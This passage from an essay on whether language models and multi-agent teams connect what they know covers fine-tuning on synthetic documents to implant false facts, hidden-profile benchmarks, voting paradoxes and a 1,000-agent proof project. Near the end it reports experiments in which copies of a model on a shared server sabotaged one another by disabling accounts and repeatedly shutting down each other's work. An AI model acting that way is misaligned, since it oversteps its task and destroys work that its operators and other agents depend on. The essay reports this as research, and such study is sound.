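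An implanted belief can spread further if the training is more thorough. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter model on 40,000 synthetic documents for each false fact. One was that cakes usually bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The false temperature often affected the model's answers on tasks that never mentioned it, such as writing software for a smart oven, describing safety rules for a commercial bakery or estimating a bakery's equipment maintenance budget. Methods that directly rewrote a small part of the weights did much worse.

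This is good evidence that a stored fact can influence conclusions on other subjects. It is less clear how many of the connections the model made itself. The researchers based the documents on a detailed description of a world in which the fact was true, including some of its implications, so the training text may have stated some of the connections explicitly.

Some implanted beliefs guided a model's answers in one situation but not in another. A model trained to believe that gravity weakens with the cube of distance used that rule to solve physics problems. But it could identify the rule as false when researchers showed it a passage stating the rule and asked what was wrong. Lewis's beliefs about Princeton depended on the situation in a similar way.

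Putting a false fact in the prompt has a different effect. In Sutradhar and Roger (2026), *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, an ordinary model sometimes went along with such a fact but almost always attributed it to the prompt. On simple questions, it treated the fact as its own knowledge only 9 percent of the time. This rose to 86 percent after the model was trained on documents about 10,000 other false facts, with each document's fact stated in the prompt. So a model can have full access to a statement without accepting it, and anyone applying the holism test to a model has to decide whether everything in its context counts as something it knows.

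### Facts scattered through a longer text

Models can be very good at finding one planted fact in a long text, but combining facts from different places is harder, especially with other material in between. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, reported that models tended to guess at random when the prompt contained distracting statements.

*Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested language models on what it calls arguably the simplest two-hop question. The text gives three people's birth years, says that three other people were each born in the same year as one of them, and asks when one of those other three was born. Guessing gives 33.3 percent. The best models in the study, which had 8 billion parameters, scored about 50 percent. With 500 tokens of background text, roughly a page, most of their advantage over guessing disappeared.

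The larger models that Detkov and colleagues tested answered every two-hop question correctly despite 16 decoy chains, so a model can connect facts despite a small amount of distracting text. It is less clear how much text a model can handle before it starts to miss connections. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) put 500 facts about drugs into a prompt and asked 19 questions that each required two of them. The model answered 6 correctly (31.6 percent), compared with 15 when a separate system retrieved only the relevant facts. With so few questions, the true rate for the full prompt could be from about 13 to 57 percent, and the study was promoting the retrieval system.

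Still, the improvement suggests that poor searching was a large part of the problem. The model had all the facts it needed both times, and it did better when it had fewer facts to sort through. Shortening the prompt would not have removed a barrier between two subjects.

### A frame-problem test in words

Oka (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, tried to test the frame problem directly. Oka has the model act as a city guide and gives it a list of ten things happening nearby, including children playing in a square, mimosa flowering in a park and an apartment building that could collapse at any moment. The model has to separate the items that affect a visitor's route to the library from those it can ignore, and then suggest a route. It also has to revise the plan because the path near a café has closed and the visitor wants to take a train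 to a museum afterwards.

Oka gave the prompt five times to each of 13 models or model versions. The maximum score was 60, with marks for skills such as selecting relevant information and adapting to changes. OpenAI's o3 averaged 53.6 and GPT-4o averaged 47.0, while several small models scored 10 or less. GPT-4o was also the only judge. It scored the answers without the models' names, but no human scored them, and Oka says its marks should be checked against human judgment. Current models are much more capable than these, so the test's design is now more interesting than the scores.

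The prompt removes much of the difficulty by listing ten items, stating that some are relevant and pointing out each change. Anyone could go through such a list one item at a time. Fodor's robot had to work out without a list which of all its beliefs dialling a number might affect. A high score therefore shows that a model can sort a few facts by relevance when asked to, but not that it would notice a relevant fact unprompted.

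A text-only test could examine this more directly. An investigator could mention the closed path once, in the middle of a long conversation about other things, and much later ask for directions to the library, then repeat the conversation without that sentence. If, over many attempts, the model reliably avoids the path only when the sentence is included, the sentence affected its answer. Changing the date on which the mimosa flowered should make no difference to the route. Repeating the test with enough facts would give an estimate of the illustrative score used for Ann and Ben without looking inside the model.

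If the model sent the visitor down the closed path, the investigator could ask it whether anything might be blocking the way. A correct answer would suggest that the model could have used the fact but had failed to look for it. But written answers can't establish how a model would act, since a model that correctly explains why the path is closed might still send a delivery robot along it.

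## How a team of AI agents connects what its members know

If one agent reads a notice about a closed path and another gives a visitor directions, the notice doesn't help the visitor unless its information is passed to the second agent. Within a single conversation, attention can connect the notice to the route without this transfer.

Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* defines a multi-agent system as several instances of a language model that run with separate conversation contexts and are coordinated by code. Each agent can use its weights and its own context, but it can use information from another agent's context only after receiving it through a message or a shared file. Developers accept this barrier because separate contexts let the agents work at the same time and give each one less text to search.

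### Three ways of joining agents

Suppose someone asks a team of agents whether to buy a house. One agent reads in the survey that there is a damp patch in the cellar. Another reads in the planning records that the council recently moved a stream closer to the house. Neither fact is alarming alone, but together they suggest that the cellar may flood. Whether the team works this out depends partly on how its developer connected the agents.

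Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) recommends that most developers start with a coordinator, which splits the question into parts and sends each to a specialist. The specialists work in their own contexts and return short reports, which the coordinator combines into an answer. The survey agent, which knows nothing about the stream, may leave the damp patch out of its report because it seems minor. Even if both facts reach the coordinator, it still has to see that they belong together. Anthropic warns that the coordinator becomes a bottleneck, and that critical details often disappear after several handoffs.

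Agents can also work as equals. Each reads its own documents, then they exchange messages for several rounds before voting or agreeing on an answer. No other agent shortens the survey agent's findings, but the survey agent has to decide to mention the damp patch, and it may not if the others are discussing the price. In larger systems, a router often delivers messages by topic, so not every agent reads everything. If the router files the message about the damp patch under "repairs", an agent that follows only "planning" will never receive it, and no error message will appear.

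With a shared memory, agents don't need to address one another. Each reads a common database or folder, does some work and records its findings there. The survey agent can record the damp patch without knowing who might need it. But the entry affects the answer only if another agent reads it, whereas a global workspace broadcasts its contents to every process. A long memory may also need to be shortened. *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (2026) is about which evidence a compressed memory should keep for a later group decision. A summary that favoured facts reported by several agents would probably drop the damp patch, since only one agent saw it.

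Agents sometimes act before reading what others have sent them. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that placed group orders for several users. Blocking the agents from ordering until they had read their messages fixed more failed orders than running the task again.

### Four merits against three

In 1985 the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus studied groups whose members together had enough information to choose correctly, although no single member had enough alone. Psychologists call this a hidden profile.

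Suppose four agents have to choose between A and B. All of them know the same three merits of B. A has four merits, and each agent knows a different one. If every merit counts equally, each agent sees three reasons for B and one for A, so they would all choose B if they voted immediately. If they pooled what they know first, they would see four reasons for A and three for B.

The table shows how the balance changes as agents reveal their merits of A one at a time.

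| Agents that have revealed their merit of A | Merits they know (A–B) | Merits the other agents know (A–B) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1–3 |
| 1 | 1–3 | 2–3 |
| 2 | 2–3 | 3–3 |
| 3 | 3–3 | 4–3 |
| 4 | 4–3 | – |

After three agents have spoken, they see a tie, and only the silent agent has reason to prefer A. If it votes for A without explaining why, the others cannot tell that it knows something they don't. A discussion can therefore bring out most of the relevant facts and still not produce the right decision.

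People find these tasks hard too. *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (2026) notes that facts spread among a group's members are not yet available to the group as a whole. It cites a review of 65 studies, in which groups talked much more about what everyone knew than about what only one member knew, and were far less likely to find the answer than groups whose members had all the facts.

### What happened when language models tried it

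Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, built a benchmark of 65 hidden-profile tasks, HiddenBench, and tried it on 15 models. In one task, four agents have to choose between North Hill, East Town and West City in an emergency. All of them know that a bridge leads to West City, that a tunnel leads to East Town and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill, which also has a driveway. Each agent also has one fact of its own:

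- The river is just below the bridge.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- A massive fire has blocked the truck.

The right answer is North Hill. This task is more like the damp cellar than the count of merits, because the facts interact in pairs. The high river and the dam together make the bridge unsafe, so one agent's fact changes the meaning of another agent's fact.

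The researchers ran each task ten times per model and did not tell the agents that their information differed. Before discussion, the models chose correctly 8 to 22 percent of the time. Afterward they averaged 30.1 percent, compared with 80.7 percent for one agent that had all the facts. Teams of Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, scoring 67.1 percent, compared with 98.1 percent for the same model alone. On three of the tasks, human groups scored 38.5 percent after discussion, and people who had all the facts scored 60.4 percent.

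Li and colleagues changed the discussion on 18 of the tasks to find out whether the teams had failed to share the facts or failed to use them.

| Percentage correct | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7 | 17.3 |
| An extra agent summarises every round | 24.1 | 71.3 |
| Agents each give one or two facts and an objection to the leading option, then vote | 80.0 | 72.7 |
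| Each agent's first message includes all its facts | 92.6 | 98.2 |

Once the facts were in the discussion, the agents could nearly always use them, so their main problem was failing to share them. In a separate test on three tasks, GPT-4.1 agents told to share all their information still scored only 46.7 percent.

Longer discussions didn't reliably help either. GPT-4.1 teams scored 23.3 percent after 15 rounds but 13.3 percent after 20. Discussion added about 35 percentage points for teams of three and less than one point for teams of seven, though the smaller teams were tested on only seven tasks and the larger ones on only five.

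These scores don't measure how often teams go wrong in ordinary work, because the tasks are meant to mislead. GPT-4.1 wrote most of them, and the researchers kept only those that GPT-4.1 agents usually failed with partial information and usually solved with all of it.

More recent models can do much better. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), groups of four agents chose between two options in decisions such as hiring someone or buying a property. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85 percent of 400 trials. Groups of the other Claude models managed 17 to 36 percent, although a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Guessing would have scored 50 percent, so most of the models did worse in groups than they would have by guessing.

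An agent may also disagree with the group and hide it. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) compared what agents recommended in public with what they answered in private. Teams failed more often when agents were prompted to conform to the majority, and forcing agents to withhold all dissent removed nearly all the benefit of discussion. But forcing them to be open helped only GPT-4o mini, whose public and private answers had differed. The other three models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, already gave the same answers in public and in private. Hidden disagreement therefore can't explain their teams' failures, which more likely came from a missing fact or a bad inference.

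But there is also good evidence that agents can do better by sharing their work. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) let agents without fixed roles share a directory while they worked on unfamiliar puzzles. A team solved up to four times as many puzzles as agents working separately. In another task, the agents had to write the smallest possible program for recognising handwritten digits. Four agents that shared their work got it down to 1,957 bytes, compared with 3,160 for the best of four separate agents and 2,461 for the best human solution.

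Park and colleagues also found that separate agents could do better when computing power was short or progress was hard to measure. This probably explains much of the contrast with hidden profiles. An agent that finds a way to make a program smaller can see at once that the discovery is worth sharing, but the survey agent can't tell from the damp patch that it will matter to someone who knows about the stream.

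### Why a team cannot vote on each belief separately

Agents that have shared everything may still disagree, as the researchers who studied the carbon-14 spike did. To have beliefs of its own, the team needs a way to derive them from its members' beliefs. Taking a majority vote on each question can leave the team with contradictory beliefs, even though it seems fair.

Suppose three agents at the delivery office agree that a parcel will be late if the bridge is closed and the van has to cross it, and on time otherwise. They disagree about whether those two conditions hold.

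| | Is the bridge closed? | Must the van cross it? | Will the parcel be late? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Agent 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each agent's beliefs are consistent. But the team's majority beliefs are that the bridge is closed, the van must cross it, and the parcel will be on time. Under the rule that every member accepts, these three can't all be true.

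The contradiction need not be rare. Suppose each agent is equally likely to answer yes or no to each of the first two questions, independently of everything else. Each agent has four possible pairs of answers, so the team has 4³ = 64 possible combinations. The contradiction occurs in six of them, or about 9 percent, because the three agents can fill the three roles in the table in six ways. In a very large team the chance approaches 25 percent. About a quarter of the time, a majority says yes to each question, but only about a quarter of the members say yes to both, so most members still expect the parcel to be on time.

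List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that replacing majority voting with some other formula doesn't remove the problem. Their theorem covers any set of questions that includes two premises and their conjunction, such as "the bridge is closed and the van must cross it". A rule for such questions cannot do all of the following:

- accept any consistent set of opinions from each member
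- treat all members equally
- settle every proposition in the same way, using only the members' opinions on that proposition
- always give the team a complete and consistent set of beliefs

A team can avoid this problem if it stops treating all its agents equally, or stops treating the conclusion in the same way as the premises. It could let one agent decide everything, or it could vote only on the bridge and the van and deduce the conclusion from those votes. With the second method, the team would believe that the parcel will be late, although two of its three members believe that it won't. If a team can have beliefs of its own, this would be one, since it isn't just what most of the members think.

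The theorem is also related to Fodor's claim that support for a belief depends on the rest of the belief system. A group can't ensure that its beliefs are consistent if it settles each one without regard to the others. This requirement is much weaker than Fodor's Quinean property, because a group can be consistent and still prefer a needlessly complicated theory.

### A thousand agents and one theorem

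*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how 1,000 agents, all running an early version of Claude Fable 5.2, wrote a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that a computer can check line by line. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2.

One agent was the lead and the other 999 were helpers. They started with 60 statements to prove (the theorem and 59 intermediate results), 47 smaller results from an earlier project, and a one-sentence outline of the proof. The researchers told the lead to divide up the problem and the helpers to expect work from the lead. They gave no other advice about how to organise the team or prove the statements.

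Each agent had its own virtual machine and its own branch of the project, a copy it could change without affecting the others. The agents used a shared database to claim tasks, leave notes and record finished work. When an agent proved one of the statements, it submitted the proof to the main branch, the version they all shared, and a grader checked it. The team therefore combined a coordinator with a shared memory. The team finished in 28.7 hours.

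The shared record was important. In Anthropic's earlier work on the same theorem, the first attempts failed because agents lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. The project succeeded after the researchers adopted a platform that showed which statements depended on which others. It took a researcher and dozens of agents 11 days and about 6 billion output tokens. The team of 1,000 used about 2 billion, or roughly 2 million per agent. An agent could hardly have read everything the other 999 wrote.

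A team of AI agents can prove theorems together without pooling everything its members know. An agent that builds on another's result needs only the statement of that result, because a computer has already checked the proof, and nothing anyone learns later can weaken a statement that has been correctly proved. Fodor's argument was about non-demonstrative reasoning, in which an unexpected fact may always count against a conclusion. A team can therefore be excellent at proving theorems and still fail to connect related facts that different members know.

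Choosing a route to the proof is closer to what Fodor had in mind. If one helper spent three hours finding out that a promising method could not work, the other helpers would have a reason to change their plans, but no grader would pass the finding on. It would reach them only if the helper left a note or told the lead, and the others looked.

### Coordinators, modules and people

A coordinator does much the same job as Fodor's central systems. Any fact in the agents' reports can affect any part of its answer, so it can reason about those facts as well as a single model can reason about the facts in its context.

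But this may only show that the coordinator is one mind. The specialists would then be something like its eyes and ears, and we still count a person as one mind even though she can't report the early stages of her own vision. The comparison fails for the survey agent, because the early stages of vision are not beliefs, whereas that agent could answer questions about the damp patch and give its own opinion on whether to buy the house. If the team includes the survey agent, the team has a relevant fact that it didn't use in reaching its conclusion.

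A team of equals has no central member, so it looks more like the mind that defenders of massive modularity describe. If they are right, a person is also a team of parts, none of which knows everything she knows. It would then be inconsistent to count a person as one mind but deny that a team of equals is one just because it has no centre.

A person connects facts much more reliably than a team of agents does. The woman who heard about the burst pipe connected it with the budget within seconds, while GPT-4.1 teams in ordinary discussion found the answer only 3.7 percent of the time on the 18 HiddenBench tasks in the table above. But this is a difference of degree, and a simple procedure removed most of it. Asking each agent for a fact or two and an objection raised the score to 80 percent, although the request contained none of the missing facts. A friend's question about the railway might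 have helped Lewis in Nassau Street in much the same way.

But in the delivery office, the same request would also get Ben to share his four facts, without making him and Ann one mind. So a team that connects its knowledge after a prompt may be only a well-run group.

I think the nature of the parts is a better reason to treat people and teams differently. Each agent in a hidden-profile task has an opinion on the team's question before the discussion starts, whereas a module for recognising faces has no opinion about the house. Even after the agents have shared all their facts, each of the four draws its own conclusion, and somebody has to count the votes. Such a team fits the description of a federation quite well, but a set of modules that each contribute one step to a shared conclusion does not.

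A federation can still be an agent. In *Q&A*, an interview with Franklin and Rachman (2026), Christian List says that an agent must represent its surroundings, have goals and be able to act on its surroundings to pursue them. A crowd moving through a public space doesn't qualify, but a suitably organised company does. The Fermat team seems to qualify too, since it had a goal, a database that recorded the state of the work and the means to change that state. But none of these conditions requires that the parts of a group be able to share what they know.

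### Copies of one model

All 1,000 agents in the Fermat team had the same weights, which no human team can match. Each agent could use everything the model had learned in training, so none had to tell another what a prime number is.

The hidden-profile experiments show that identical weights do little to settle whether a team connects what its members know. Li and colleagues compared four copies of a model with one copy of the same model. The four copies averaged 30.1 percent, and the single copy averaged 80.7 percent. The four copies did worse because the facts were in separate contexts.

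An investigator could use the electrician's method here, changing one stored fact and seeing which answers change. Changing one agent's context would at first affect only that agent, which might suggest that a thousand agents are a thousand minds. Changing the weights would affect every copy that runs from the same file, but not a copy that runs from a separate one. This difference in hardware seems a poor basis for counting minds, even with respect to what the copies learned in training, because moving a copy to a new file would hardly turn one mind into two. It seems better to think of the copies as people who have memorised the same encyclopaedia.

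A split-brain patient is a closer comparison, since his hemispheres may share old knowledge but differ in what they have just seen. In daily life, his eye movements soon let both hemispheres see most of the same things, whereas two agents with different tasks can keep accumulating different information all day.

Copies tend to behave alike. When Anthropic started 30 agents at once on the same project, 18 of them named their branch "mvp-game-loop". They agreed without communicating, just as two people who independently add 7 and 5 get the same answer.

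Agreement among copies of a model is less informative because they may all have made the same mistake. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) used Hanabi, a cooperative card game, to measure how often three copies all misjudged the same teammate. If each copy were wrong 20 percent of the time and their mistakes were independent, all three would be wrong together 0.8 percent of the time (0.2³). In the experiment, some teammates were harder to judge than others, which alone made joint errors 3.8 to 11.2 times as common as they would be if mistakes were independent. For Claude Opus 5.5, joint errors were 1.66 times as common as this difference in difficulty would explain. Mixing different models would remove that additional increase but not the effect of hard cases.

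Copies don't automatically share aims either, and like the linked chess players, they can be opponents despite having a great deal of knowledge in common. Anthropic gave three copies of the same model access to one server and told each to rewrite the same program in a different language. At first, none knew that the others existed. They soon began to sabotage one another, disabling accounts and writing scripts that repeatedly shut down the others' work. With Mythos 5, 98 percent of the 120 trials ended in a truce, but most of those with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

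Even cooperating agents can be counted in more than one way. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini had 16 agents write a 100,000-line program over nearly 2,000 sessions, or about 125 sessions each. A new session starts with an empty context, so information from earlier sessions reaches it only through the files, even if those sessions belonged to the "same" agent. The team could therefore be counted as one system by weights, 16 by agents, or nearly 2,000 by contexts. The holism test gives most support to counting contexts, because the barriers to information were between them.
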